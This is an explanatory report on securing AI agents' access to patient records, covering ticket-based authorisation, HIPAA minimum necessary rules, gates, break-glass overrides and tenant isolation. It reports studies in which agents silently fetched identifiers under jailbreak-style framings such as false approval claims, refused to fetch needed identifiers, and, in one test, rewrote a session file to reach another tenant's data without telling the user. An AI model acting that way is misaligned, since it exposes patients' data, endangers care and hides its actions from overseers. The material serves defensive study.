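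Under the proposal, an issuer that the hospitals trust verifies the patient's identity and signs a ticket. The ticket identifies the patient and lists the permitted data as SMART scopes, such as `patient/Observation.rs`. It also specifies which hospitals may accept it and when it expires, which is after one hour in the draft's sample ticket. The agent's software sends the ticket to each hospital's authorization server, along with separate proof of its own identity. The hospital checks the ticket's signature, issuer and expiry, and whether anyone has revoked it. The hospital then issues its own access token, which may allow less access than the ticket, without requiring the patient to log in.

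The issuer can bind a ticket to the agent's cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies the ticket can't redeem it. The draft requires some form of binding when individuals get access to their own records, but leaves it optional between organisations. Binding doesn't help if the agent itself is misled, because the agent's software holds the right key. A ticket that works at many hospitals can also expose more data than a one-patient token does, because it may give access to records from everywhere that one patient has been treated.

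Tickets would include part of the reason for access, which scopes do not. Each ticket has a type, such as a patient's access to their own data or an insurer's decision on a claim, and may name the party requesting the data. A hospital can apply different rules to each type. Tickets do not control what the recipient does with the data afterwards, which Argonaut leaves to contracts and law.

The draft doesn't distinguish programs that a person operates from those that run on their own. Each hospital or hospital network would decide whether AI agents may register and redeem tickets. The access limits in a ticket concern reading and searching, so a ticket would not authorise the lisinopril renewal.

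The specification is at an early stage and changes regularly. Version 0.1.0, dated 5 August 2026, is not an authorised HL7 publication. Argonaut intends to hand the specification to HL7 for standardisation if early users' experience supports that. A hospital buying an agent now can't count on its EHR accepting tickets.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is still working out its guidance for agents. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) to get comments on a possible demonstration project. Booth and colleagues ask several questions that a clinic with a refill agent also faces: how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how to tie those actions to a person's approval, and how to determine whether a user may see what an agent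 has assembled from several sources.

The project's proposed scope fits only part of health care. Its three sample uses are office work, security monitoring and software development. It would cover agents inside an organisation and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It would therefore apply to the clinic's refill agent, but probably not to an unknown agent that contacts the clinic on a patient's behalf.

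The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The listing still describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST has meanwhile started a series of posts. The first, *Back to the Future*, from August, covers bad habits such as shared logins and keys that never expire, and recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

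On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines, developed with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). A hospital could apply the same recommendations to its agents' tokens, but the guidelines don't cover how to decide which charts an agent should open.

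NCCoE's agent project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still soliciting comments, according to its project page. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, NCCoE's current term for AI.) NCCoE intends to produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. For now, a hospital has to assemble its own design from SMART, OAuth and its EHR vendor's settings.

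## Minimum necessary access and emergency override

A scoped credential determines which data the refill agent may open, but this can include data the agent doesn't need for its current step. While the agent checks lisinopril for interactions with spironolactone, its token may also cover the patient's address, date of birth and insurance number, because other steps in the clinic's work use them. If the agent fetches these details, the EHR logs a properly authorised request, and the result of the interaction check does not change.

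### What HIPAA requires

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires a hospital, clinic or insurer to make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI it uses, discloses or requests to the "minimum necessary to accomplish the intended purpose" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). The 2013 amendments, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, extend this duty to business associates, the outside companies that handle PHI for a hospital. A company that runs a refill agent for a clinic would normally be a business associate.

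The standard's most important exemption for clinical agents covers "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment". Disclosures send PHI outside the organisation. The exemption doesn't mention uses, which keep PHI inside, so it is narrower than people often assume.

| Step | Legal category | Does the standard apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the clinic's own chart | Use | Yes |
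| The agent asks another hospital for a potassium result | Request by a provider for treatment | No |
| The clinic sends the renewal to the pharmacy | Disclosure to a provider for treatment | No |
| The clinic bills the insurer | Disclosure for payment | Yes, apart from fields that the standard claim format requires |
| The patient downloads the chart | Disclosure to the individual | No |

Even where the standard applies, an organisation can meet it with a general policy. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), states that "case-by-case review of each use is not required". Instead, the organisation identifies which groups of staff need PHI for their jobs, which types they need and under what conditions. A hospital may let everyone involved in treatment open the entire record as needed, provided its policy states this explicitly and justifies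 it.

A hospital could probably comply with HIPAA by writing a policy that gives its refill agent access to whole charts and justifying that policy once, without ever checking whether a particular tool call was necessary. HIPAA doesn't require a per-call necessity rule, but a hospital may adopt one for its agents. Such a rule is stricter because it requires this check for every call, including treatment requests that HIPAA exempts from its minimum necessary standard.

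There are good reasons for the law to be looser with people. A nurse who had to justify each screen would lose time with patients, and HHS does not want the standard to hinder timely care. NCVHS (2016), the committee that advises HHS on health data, recommended leaving the treatment exemption unchanged and having organisations adopt written criteria and a procedure for deciding what is necessary. The time argument is much weaker for an agent, because software can check a tool call in a fraction of a second and the doctor can still open the chart herself.

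A revision of the Privacy Rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO, and HHS describes it as promoting the sharing of PHI for care coordination. HHS's original 2021 proposal included a new exemption from the minimum necessary standard for coordinating an individual patient's care. A clinic whose agent coordinates care for individual patients should check the final text before relying on the table above.

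### An experiment with 374,000 trials

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured how often agents fetch identifying data that their task doesn't require. They generated 100 synthetic patients and replaced each one's name, address, Social Security number and other direct identifiers with canaries, which are made-up values that a program can search for later. The agent could get the canaries only through one tool, which returned ten identifiers at a time and was always described as restricted. Two other tools returned clinical information and lab results without identifiers.

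Five of the nine tasks required only clinical data: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes drugs, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking drug interactions. The other four, which included confirming a date of birth and looking up a record number, required an identifier.

The agent received one of four sets of standing instructions, called boundary levels. The loosest required it to gather everything it could with every tool. The second had no privacy instruction, the third told the agent to access identifiers only when strictly necessary, and the strictest was a formal policy based on HIPAA's standard.

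They also tested seven framings of the user's request. One was a plain request, and in the others the user claimed to be a senior medical auditor, demanded output in FHIR format, declared an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy constraints, told it to pull the full record first, or falsely claimed that all tool calls were approved. The clinical tasks used all seven framings and the identifier tasks used five, so a complete run had 22,000 trials. They ran three models five times each, with the framings reworded, and two models once each because of cost, for a total of 17 runs and 374,000 trials.

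In each trial, the model first chose its tools and received the results, then wrote an answer from those results with no further tool calls allowed. The researchers counted a trial as silent access if the model had called the identifier tool but no canary appeared in the answer.

The table covers the five clinical tasks, for which every call to the identifier tool was unnecessary. The middle columns combine the three boundary levels at which the agent wasn't told to gather everything.

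| Model | Trials with unneeded access | Trials with silent access | Silent access under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stricter instructions greatly reduced unneeded calls. When told to gather everything, the first three models in the table made unneeded calls in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials, compared with 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest policy. GPT-5.5 fell from 20.9% to 0.5% when the instruction to gather everything was removed, and to zero at the two stricter levels. Claude Opus 4.8 made no unneeded calls at any level, even when told to gather everything.

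Six of the seven framings pushed the agent towards the identifiers, so the rates in the table are higher than a clinic would see from honest users. The first three models made unneeded calls in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when given a plain request with no order to gather everything, compared with 43% to 76% when given the false claim of approval. Under the strictest policy, all the remaining silent access came from framings that included an order to override restrictions or a claim that approval existed, and none came from the invented emergency.

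The unneeded data didn't clearly improve the answers. Another model graded them on a four-point scale, and the average scores with and without identifier access differed by less than 0.14 points for all three models. The one large difference, for DeepSeek under the false claim of approval, arose partly because many of the answers without identifier access contained no clinical content. A second grader agreed only moderately with the first, so a small benefit is still possible.

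Newer models have replaced several of those tested, and the two best performers had only one run each. The comparison between models is therefore less reliable than the effect of the instructions and framings, which the researchers tested across five wordings. They also decided which tasks needed identifiers without having a clinician check their decisions.

Real charts are harder to divide than these synthetic ones. A clinical note may include the patient's name and her daughter's phone number, so a hospital can't always put identifiers behind a separate tool. The experiment also doesn't count unnecessary access to sensitive clinical data. A refill agent that read an old psychiatric note when it only needed a potassium level would have counted as well behaved, as long as it never called the identifier tool.

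### Checking each call before it runs

A pre-execution gate is a check outside the agent that allows or refuses each tool call before it runs. It applies complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access to every object, including repeat accesses. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) takes this principle from Saltzer and Schroeder. A token check at the start of a session doesn't satisfy it, because the agent's need for access can end long before the token expires.

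Lee and colleagues tested gates on calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. Of the 5,188 calls to the identifier tool, 3,832 were necessary and 1,356 were unnecessary. In one gate, DeepSeek judged its own calls, and in another, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. Both models saw the user's request, the policy, the tool's description and the agent's reasoning, but never the patient's identifiers. A third gate was a fixed rule that allowed a call if the type of task required identifiers.

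| Gate | Unneeded calls allowed | Needed calls blocked | Silent access that took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 3.72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro judges its own calls | 0.885% (12 of 1,356) | 1.253% (48 of 3,832) | 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 judges DeepSeek's calls | 0% | 0.574% (22 of 3,832) | 0% |
| Fixed rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results are a best case because the instructions for the model-based gates contained the criterion the researchers had used to label the tasks, and the fixed rule read the labels directly, so it couldn't make a mistake. In a hospital, somebody has to write the criterion, and requests such as "sort out her medicines before discharge" don't come with a label. The researchers measured wrongly blocked calls under only two framings, and they didn't let the agent retry or look for another route after a refusal.

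The largest gap in the tests is that they included no injected content. Every attack came from the user, whereas the oxycodone instruction in the refill example comes from an imported letter. A model-based gate that reads the agent's reasoning might be vulnerable to such a letter, since a misled agent can repeat the attacker's argument in its reasoning. All 12 unneeded calls that DeepSeek approved for itself came from the framing with an instruction to ignore privacy constraints, so the attack that produced the calls also worked on the gate. A fixed rule doesn't have this weakness because it reads no free text.

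A refill starts with the pharmacy's request, so the clinic already knows the task. A fixed rule can allow access to medications, allergies, blood pressures and relevant lab results, and refuse everything else. The clinic needs a model-based gate only for work that arrives as free text. That gate adds an extra model call and another system that handles PHI-related requests.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six outcomes a gate can choose besides allowing or refusing a request, including narrowing it, deferring it and escalating it to a person. If the refill agent requests the whole chart, for instance, the gate could return only the four permitted kinds of data and let the refill go ahead. Tallam's gate also tracks the session, so it can forbid an agent that has read confidential material from sending anything outside.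 A prototype of the decision-making component took less than ten microseconds per decision, which is negligible next to a model's response time. Tallam hasn't yet tested the full design with working agents.

### What the access log has to record

Under the strictest policy in the experiment, about 48% to 93% of unneeded accesses left no trace of the identifiers in the answer, depending on the model. An auditor who reads only the answers would catch about 7% to 52% of these accesses. Auditing the answers more carefully wouldn't help much, because a good answer about a drug interaction doesn't need to include the patient's address, even if the agent fetched it.

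The access log is the only reliable evidence, and most EHRs already keep one. An ordinary entry records the user, the patient, the time and the part of the record opened. Lee and colleagues recommend also logging each agent tool call with its task and purpose of use. An interaction check should never include a request for identifiers, so a privacy officer could then search for any that did. Without the task and purpose, nobody can tell from an entry such as "patient 4417, demographics, 10:42" whether the agent was confirming the patient's identity or collecting addresses.

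The clinic's software has to supply the task recorded in the log, because a misled agent that writes its own purpose can enter "identity verification" for every request. The log should also include calls the gate refused, because a sudden run of refusals may be the earliest sign that an agent is compromised.

A December 2025 proposal known as HTI-5 would have dropped the audit report requirement from US certification rules for EHRs, along with others such as multi-factor authentication, according to Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability*. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 cut 14 of 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34 and kept every privacy and security criterion. Hospitals can still expect a certified EHR to produce audit reports, but those reports won't necessarily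 identify an agent's task.

### When the agent doesn't open what it needs

Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers without need, but it sometimes failed to open them when it should have. At the boundary level that limited access to what was "strictly necessary", it didn't fetch the identifiers in about 308 of the 2,000 trials (15.4%) that required them for tasks such as confirming a date of birth or looking up a record number.

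An agent that avoids the identifier tool to protect privacy can endanger patients. Suppose a clinic has two patients with the same name and receives a letter with a potassium result for one of them. The agent should compare dates of birth before it uses the result. Otherwise, it may renew one patient's lisinopril based on the other's blood test.

Gates that wrongly refuse calls cause the same problem. A clinic that handles 40 refills a day, with five chart requests per refill, makes 200 requests a day. If their error rates carried over, the Claude gate would block about one necessary request a day, and DeepSeek's self-check would block two or three. Staff can deal with one refusal a day if they know about it.

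An access refusal is worse when nobody notices it. Suppose a psychiatrist has prescribed lithium for the refill patient, and the clinic hides psychiatric prescriptions from most users, including the agent. Lisinopril can raise lithium to toxic levels. If the EHR leaves lithium out of the medication list, the agent finds no interaction and drafts the renewal. The EHR should return a notice that the list is incomplete, and the agent should pass the case to the doctor. The notice slightly reduces privacy by revealing that something in the chart is restricted, but the agent can't work safely without it.

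Zhang and colleagues make a similar recommendation for agents in general. When a release of data isn't clearly justified, their design can have the agent ask the user for an explicit justification instead of denying the release outright. They warn that people tend to avoid burdensome security controls or switch them off.

### How break-glass access works

No administrator can predict every record a clinician will need, so hospitals have dealt with the consequences of denying access for decades. Break-glass access is an emergency override that opens a record at once and logs the access for later review. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass, which anyone can break but others will notice.

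Suppose a patient arrives unconscious in the emergency department, and a doctor who has never treated her tries to open her psychiatric record. The EHR displays a warning that the record is restricted. The doctor selects or types a reason and may have to re-enter a password. The record then opens immediately. The EHR marks the access in its log, and a privacy officer later checks whether the doctor was treating that patient. This is called break-glass access, and many hospitals use it as part of the emergency procedure that HIPAA's Security Rule requires.

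The override protects privacy only if staff use it rarely enough for somebody to review it. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system where staff could open a record outside their normal permissions by giving a reason. It concluded that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The stated reasons were mostly predefined or uninformative, and the log was too large to search for misuse.

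One Norwegian system from two decades ago may not be typical, since it relied heavily on the override. A hospital that restricts only a few sensitive records would probably use the override much less. The logs still illustrate the danger of permissions that are too narrow for normal work. Staff may learn to click through the warning, and any improper accesses are hard to find among the many proper ones. A hospital that sees frequent overrides should therefore widen the permissions that cause them and keep the override for cases it couldn't have planned for.

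### Whether an agent should hold the override

The reason to give an agent the override is speed. An agent preparing a summary for the emergency team could open an unconscious patient's restricted record and find a lithium prescription before the doctor starts reading the summary. If the agent has to wait for a person's approval, the summary may arrive without its most important fact.

But break-glass access works because the person using it may have to answer for it. A doctor knows that a colleague may ask about the access next week, and that she could lose her job if it was improper. An agent has no job to lose, and it can produce a fluent reason for any record it opens, so its written justifications would be worth even less than the already poor evidence in the Norwegian logs.

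The override is also an obvious target for an attacker. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the false claim of approval led the first three models in the table to make unneeded calls far more often than a plain request did. An agent with an override would have to make a similar judgement about whether an exception applies before opening restricted records. The invented emergency was much less effective, but the researchers tested it only in a user's request, never in a planted document.

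The agent's speed is useful, but it makes later review of emergency overrides impractical. If a compromised agent can override its one-patient limit whenever it judges there is an emergency, it can open 28,800 records in an eight-hour session, giving a plausible reason for each. At two minutes each, reviewing the entries would take a privacy officer 960 hours.

An agent should be able to request an emergency override but not invoke one itself. In an emergency department, for example, the agent would tell the doctor that the patient has a restricted record and that it needs to see the medications listed there. The doctor would press one button and give a reason under her own name. The EHR would then issue a token for that patient's restricted medications, valid for perhaps 15 minutes, and the log would link her approval to everything the agent opens with the token. Lee and colleagues call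 for a similar arrangement, in which every refusal comes with a logged override that somebody vouches for, because a hard block may encourage people to look for workarounds.

When a clinician is present, as is nearly always the case in an emergency, approving the agent's override request takes a few seconds. Where even that is too slow, the hospital can give the emergency agent standing access to the medications and allergies of every patient currently registered in the department. This is an ordinary permission, limited to perhaps 60 patients, and it doesn't require the model to judge what counts as an emergency. As with any permission prompt, doctors will stop reading the override requests if the agent makes too many.

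### How strict the limits should be

Per-call limits on an agent's access reduce exposure of patient data with little inconvenience to the doctor, who can still open the full chart herself. In the experiment, answers were not clearly worse when agents did not access identifiers. For a narrow, repetitive task such as a refill, the clinic can also work out in advance what data the agent needs.

Narrow access is harder to justify for open-ended work. A doctor investigating an unexplained fever may find the answer in a three-year-old travel note that no one would have listed as necessary. An agent limited to recent notes would miss it. The law reflects this difficulty by letting treating staff read the whole record, and a hospital that applies the refill agent's limits to a diagnostic agent may get worse diagnoses. It makes more sense to let the diagnostic agent read one patient's whole chart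 and block access to every other chart.

Critics also argue that strict limits push staff towards tools that nobody controls. Such tools can expose a lot of patient data. In October 2026, for example, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). They were patients of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center (Colon, 2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*).

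*AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026) summarises further cases from The HIPAA Journal. Over ten days in June 2026, staff at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered radiology information into AI tools, including record numbers and clinical details but no names. The institution found out in September. At a mental health facility run by Washington State, an employee repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries that contained patients' names, diagnoses and drugs. The article also cites a survey in which 40% of hospital staff had found colleagues using unapproved AI tools and 20% admitted to using one themselves.

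None of these accounts shows that strict limits drove staff to use unapproved AI. The employee who drafted case summaries may have had an approved tool that was too restricted, may have had no approved tool, or may never have checked for one. Imprivata's survey doesn't show it either. It found that AI is deployed without formal approval at least occasionally in 72% of the organisations surveyed, but it didn't establish why.

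Still, a hospital setting limits on an agent should compare the agent's privacy risks with those of the workarounds staff may use instead. If an approved agent reads one note too many, the data stays inside the hospital's systems and the access is logged, whereas a chart that a nurse pastes into a personal account reaches an outside company, and the hospital may not find out for months. Hospitals should therefore track how often their gates refuse requests that staff then complete by hand. If a limit blocks the same legitimate task every day, staff will probably stop using the agent, and changing the limit does less harm to privacy than losing those users would.

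### Information blocking and AI agents

The 21st Century Cures Act can make it unlawful for a hospital to refuse an outside agent access to records. HIPAA permits a hospital to send a chart to another provider for treatment but doesn't require it to. The Cures Act, however, prohibits information blocking, which LexBlog describes as a practice likely to interfere with access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless an exception applies. The prohibition covers health care providers, developers of certified EHRs and the networks that exchange records.

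The rules have little bearing on a clinic that limits its own refill agent, since the clinic isn't keeping the data from anyone else. They matter when another clinic's agent or a patient's agent requests the chart, or when an EHR developer refuses to connect an agent that the clinic bought from a competitor.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the proposal's definitions of "access" and "use" would have covered automated means, "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems". Existing rules let a record holder refuse, in some cases, a third party's request to modify health information. The proposal would have removed that ground for refusal, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. An agent that drafts renewals makes this kind of request, so the change would have made some agents harder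 to refuse.

Neither change is in force. HHS finalised HTI-5 on 26 October 2026 but postponed the information-blocking parts, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). The final text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), amends the certification rules but not the information-blocking regulations. ONC is the HHS office that writes both.

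Companies' views of the delay matched their commercial interests. The EHR Association, whose members would have to open their systems to agents, welcomed the extra time. *HTI-5 and the Future of Health Data Infrastructure*, from the health-data company Innovaccer, had urged HHS to adopt the changes and argued that a retreat would reward vendors that profit from controlling access.

The current rules neither mention nor exclude AI agents. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet on the proposed amendment, says the new wording is meant to "emphasize" that the definitions include automated access, which suggests ONC believes they already include it. A hospital that refuses every AI agent on principle is therefore taking a legal risk even without the amendment.

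The revised HIPAA Privacy Rule will soon give patients' agents a stronger legal basis. It defines personal health applications, which are controlled by patients rather than hospitals, and gives patients rights to have their records sent to these applications. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the deadline for answering a patient's request falls from 30 calendar days to 15, with one possible extension of 30 days. Hospitals have to comply by July 2027. Disclosures to the patient are exempt from the minimum necessary standard, so a hospital can't use that standard to limit what the patient receives, even if an AI agent will read it.

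Hospitals can still impose security limits on outside agents under an exception in the information-blocking rules. The exception covers security measures that address a specific risk and that the hospital applies consistently and without discrimination. A rule that every outside program must identify itself, use a one-patient token and stay under a request limit would be much easier to defend than a ban on AI. The hospital should record the risk each limit addresses before it refuses anyone, because the exception depends on that reasoning.

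## Keeping organisations' and patients' data apart

Many clinics rent their EHR from a vendor that stores the records of hundreds of organisations on the same service. Each of these organisations is called a tenant. Tenant isolation keeps one tenant's data away from every other tenant's users and agents. Patient isolation keeps one patient's data out of a task that concerns another patient, even when both attend the same clinic.

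Patient isolation and tenant isolation can fail independently. If the refill agent copies a potassium result from another patient at the same clinic into its draft, only patient isolation has failed. If the vendor's search tool gives the agent a letter about the right patient from a hospital that never released it, only tenant isolation has failed.

Access tokens limited to one patient help keep both organisations' and patients' data apart at the EHR's FHIR interface. But agents also use databases, search indexes and saved notes that may never check the token, so the data in these needs to be separated too.

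### Four designs for separating tenants

The weakest common design filters data in application code. One table holds every hospital's medication orders, with a column for the hospital's number, and the program adds "only hospital 12" to each query. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (*The Stochastic Deputy*, 2026) point out that developers have to remember the filter for every combination of tool and table. With 20 tools and 30 tables, that could mean 600 places. A query without the filter returns every hospital's orders and causes no error.

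Row-level security moves the filter into the database. For example, a rule on the orders table could return a row only if its hospital number matches the one attached to the connection. When the refill agent's software connects, a trusted program attaches the number 12. A query for all lisinopril orders then returns only those from hospital 12, even if a developer forgot the filter or a misled model wrote the query.

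If the software connects with an administrator's account instead, the same query returns every hospital's orders. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, administrators bypass row-level rules without any warning, and the account that owns the table does too by default. This mistake is easy to make because the program's settings may still contain the account that created the tables during setup. To catch it, the vendor can connect exactly as the agent does, with no hospital number attached, and check that the database returns nothing.

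Row-level security can also fail when programs reuse database connections, as they often do to save time, because a reused connection may still carry the previous hospital's number. An agent that can run its own database commands may also be able to change the number, since only some databases can lock it.

An access rule on one table doesn't protect the tables linked to it. Baig and colleagues audited a hotel-management database shared by many companies and found that about two fifths of the links between tables connected one company's data to another's at least once. In the worst link, 15.72% of rows did this, because a returning guest's booking at one hotel pointed to a contact record that another hotel had created. A vendor with a shared patient registry could have the same problem, so every linked table needs its own rule.

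If each hospital has a separate database with its own password and encryption key, a thief who steals one backup and its key can read only that hospital's data. But encryption doesn't restrict an agent that connects normally, because the database decrypts whatever the agent is allowed to read. If one service holds the passwords and keys for all the databases, an attacker who takes over that service can open them all.

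The strongest design gives each hospital its own cloud account, machines and administrators. Its common weakness is a management tool that can log in everywhere. In the health company's fleet that Maiti describes, an AI agent that audits security can log in to all nine machines. Maiti calls this agent the most valuable target in the fleet and stores its activity logs where it can't alter them. Maiti also warns that without row-level security, a manipulated agent could return unrestricted patient data, but none of the architecture's four layers is a database rule.

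| Design | What separates the tenants | Single mistake that exposes everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in application code | Each query asks for one tenant's rows | A developer leaves the filter out of a query |
| Row-level security | The database picks the rows | The program connects with an administrator's account |
| Separate databases and keys | Each tenant has its own database, password and key | An attacker takes over a service that holds all the passwords and keys |
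| Separate accounts and machines | Each tenant has its own servers and administrators | An attacker steals a management login that works on all of them |

Stronger separation usually costs more. Arceo and Narsing (2026) note in *Securing the Agent* that if every tenant has its own copy of the system, costs rise with the number of tenants, however little each one uses it. Row-level rules are much cheaper and needn't be slow. In tests by Baig and colleagues, a query for a user with access to 20 hotels took about 10 seconds with the application filter and 1.5 seconds with a database-level one. They attribute the slowness mainly to a missing index, which the operator could add. Row-level security is a sensible minimum for a vendor with hundreds of small clinics, while a vendor with five large hospitals can probably afford separate databases.

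### When the agent names the tenant

Many tools require the caller to name the tenant, as in "fetch orders, hospital 12", and then check that the user may access it. This works for ordinary programs, which request only what their code specifies. An agent can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. If a doctor works at three hospitals, planted text can lead the agent to name any of them, and the request passes the check because the doctor has access to all three.

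Baig and colleagues tested this in 373 trials with eight model setups. The agent worked for a user who had access to three hotels but was dealing with only one. In some trials, the user gave a plausible reason for fetching another hotel's figures, such as a comparison. In others, the request contained a fake system command, or a guest's note contained a planted instruction.

When the tool accepted a hotel number, agents given the plausible reason requested another hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server returned it every time. Whether those 26 count as leaks is debatable, because the user had asked for the comparison and was entitled to see all three hotels. The fake commands and planted notes are clearer cases and produced leaks in 46 of 132 trials. The rate depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 leaked nothing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 27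 of 36 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 18 of 36. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

An instruction never to fetch another hotel's data prevented all leaks in 33 trials where the request came with a plausible reason, but only on Claude and GPT-5.6. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. It was more reliable to remove the hotel number from the tool and have the server take it from the user's session. After that change, no agent got another hotel's data through a normal call.

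Twelve agents that could run commands on the machine got it another way, by editing or replacing the ordinary file where the test system kept the session's hotel number. Eleven were running Gemini and one GPT-5.4-mini, and none told the user. The researchers' live system keeps the number in a cryptographically signed token that an agent can't forge. A hospital's tool server needs both to keep the tenant number out of the tool's inputs and to prevent the agent from rewriting the session.

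### Search indexes and memory

Even when access rules protect a database well, the agent's software may copy its contents somewhere without those rules. A common example is a search index of embedded text, which finds passages close in meaning to the query, regardless of who is allowed to see them. A search for "raised potassium on lisinopril" may match another hospital's letter better than any letter about the right patient.

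Arceo and Narsing tested an access check using 300 documents from three invented tenants. Without the check, 98% to 100% of searches aimed at another tenant's material returned some of it. The figure is that high because nothing blocked those searches, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary queries leak. With the check, none of the searches returned another tenant's material, and all 90 attempts to bypass it by prompt injection failed. The check added about 19 milliseconds per search.

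If the software searches everyone's passages and only then removes those the user may not see, other tenants' passages can fill the list of results and leave nothing relevant. In Arceo and Narsing's test, the share of relevant passages found this way fell from 100% in an index of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. Nothing leaked, but a clinical agent could miss a letter about an allergy. Limiting a search to one patient excludes even more passages, so the index has to filter by the patient's number during the search. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, reports that Amazon's guidance for shared services recommends separate indexes or a filter on each tenant's section.

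An agent's memory can mix patients' data within a single clinic, even without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical office assistant that has saved notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes and includes them in its reply. Tenant isolation can't prevent this because both patients belong to the same practice.

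Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether the risk grows over time by saving copies of an agent's memory after different numbers of tasks. They then asked the same questions of the agent with each copy and of an agent with no memory. Across eight memory designs, the violations caused by memory tended to rise as it filled. A monitor that checked the retrieved notes before the model wrote its answer caught at least 97% of violations in held-out tests, a figure that doesn't measure false alarms.

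The surest protection is to give each patient a separate memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites the MemLeak study, in which splitting the memory store, filtering by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each stopped one user's entries from reaching another on its own. For patient-facing chatbots, Goh and colleagues recommend a separate session memory for each logged-in user.

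Filtering by owner works only if each note has one owner. If an agent condenses several charts into "patients here usually stay on 20 mg of lisinopril", the note has no single owner, and it may still reveal something about one of the patients if there are only a few. Some developers deliberately pool memory so that agents can learn from other users' tasks. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes sharing reusable experience while storing personal preferences separately, and calls for consent and safeguards in real use. A clinic could share a note on how to fill in an insurer's form, provided somebody checks that it contains no patient details.

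An agent also shouldn't handle two users' messages in one conversation. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a smart-home agent read the owner's request together with a guest's command to open the front door. The attack often worked, even on a model trained to resist injection. If a pharmacy's agent read a pharmacist's and a patient's messages together, the patient could try the same attack to get a refill.

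### Model caches and logs

A model provider's cache can leak information because the server answers faster when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one. If customers share the cache, an outsider can send a guess and time the reply. A fast reply to "Summary for Maria Lopez, HIV clinic" suggests that someone else recently sent a request that began the same way.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) used response times to detect caching at commercial providers, and reported that on some services an attacker could in principle make this kind of inference about other users. The researchers informed the providers in October 2024, so those services may have changed. The attack is much harder than reading an unprotected index, because the attacker has to guess the start of the text almost exactly.

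Many providers now keep a separate cache for each customer organisation. A gateway could undo this separation if it sends many customers' requests to a provider under its own account. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) investigates whether this happens at the gateway OpenRouter. A hospital can ask its provider how widely it shares the cache. The hospital can also start every request with a long, secret random string, so that outsiders cannot guess how its requests begin.

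Data kept in separate databases can still be combined in shared logs. A vendor may give each hospital its own database but send every tool call and result to one monitoring system, where a support engineer can search all the hospitals' data at once. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) tested separate model instances for different departments, and no attack prompt extracted another department's data. But the test covered only prompts, and the paper lists shared logs and leaked passwords for the search database as other ways data could leak.

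Logs can also record requests under the wrong tenant. In Baig and colleagues' experiment, some agents used a session file from a neighbouring trial, and their requests were logged under that trial. A hospital investigating such an entry would start with the wrong agent. Recording which machine sent each request, as well as whose credential it used, would help detect this.

### Asana and the cases in health care

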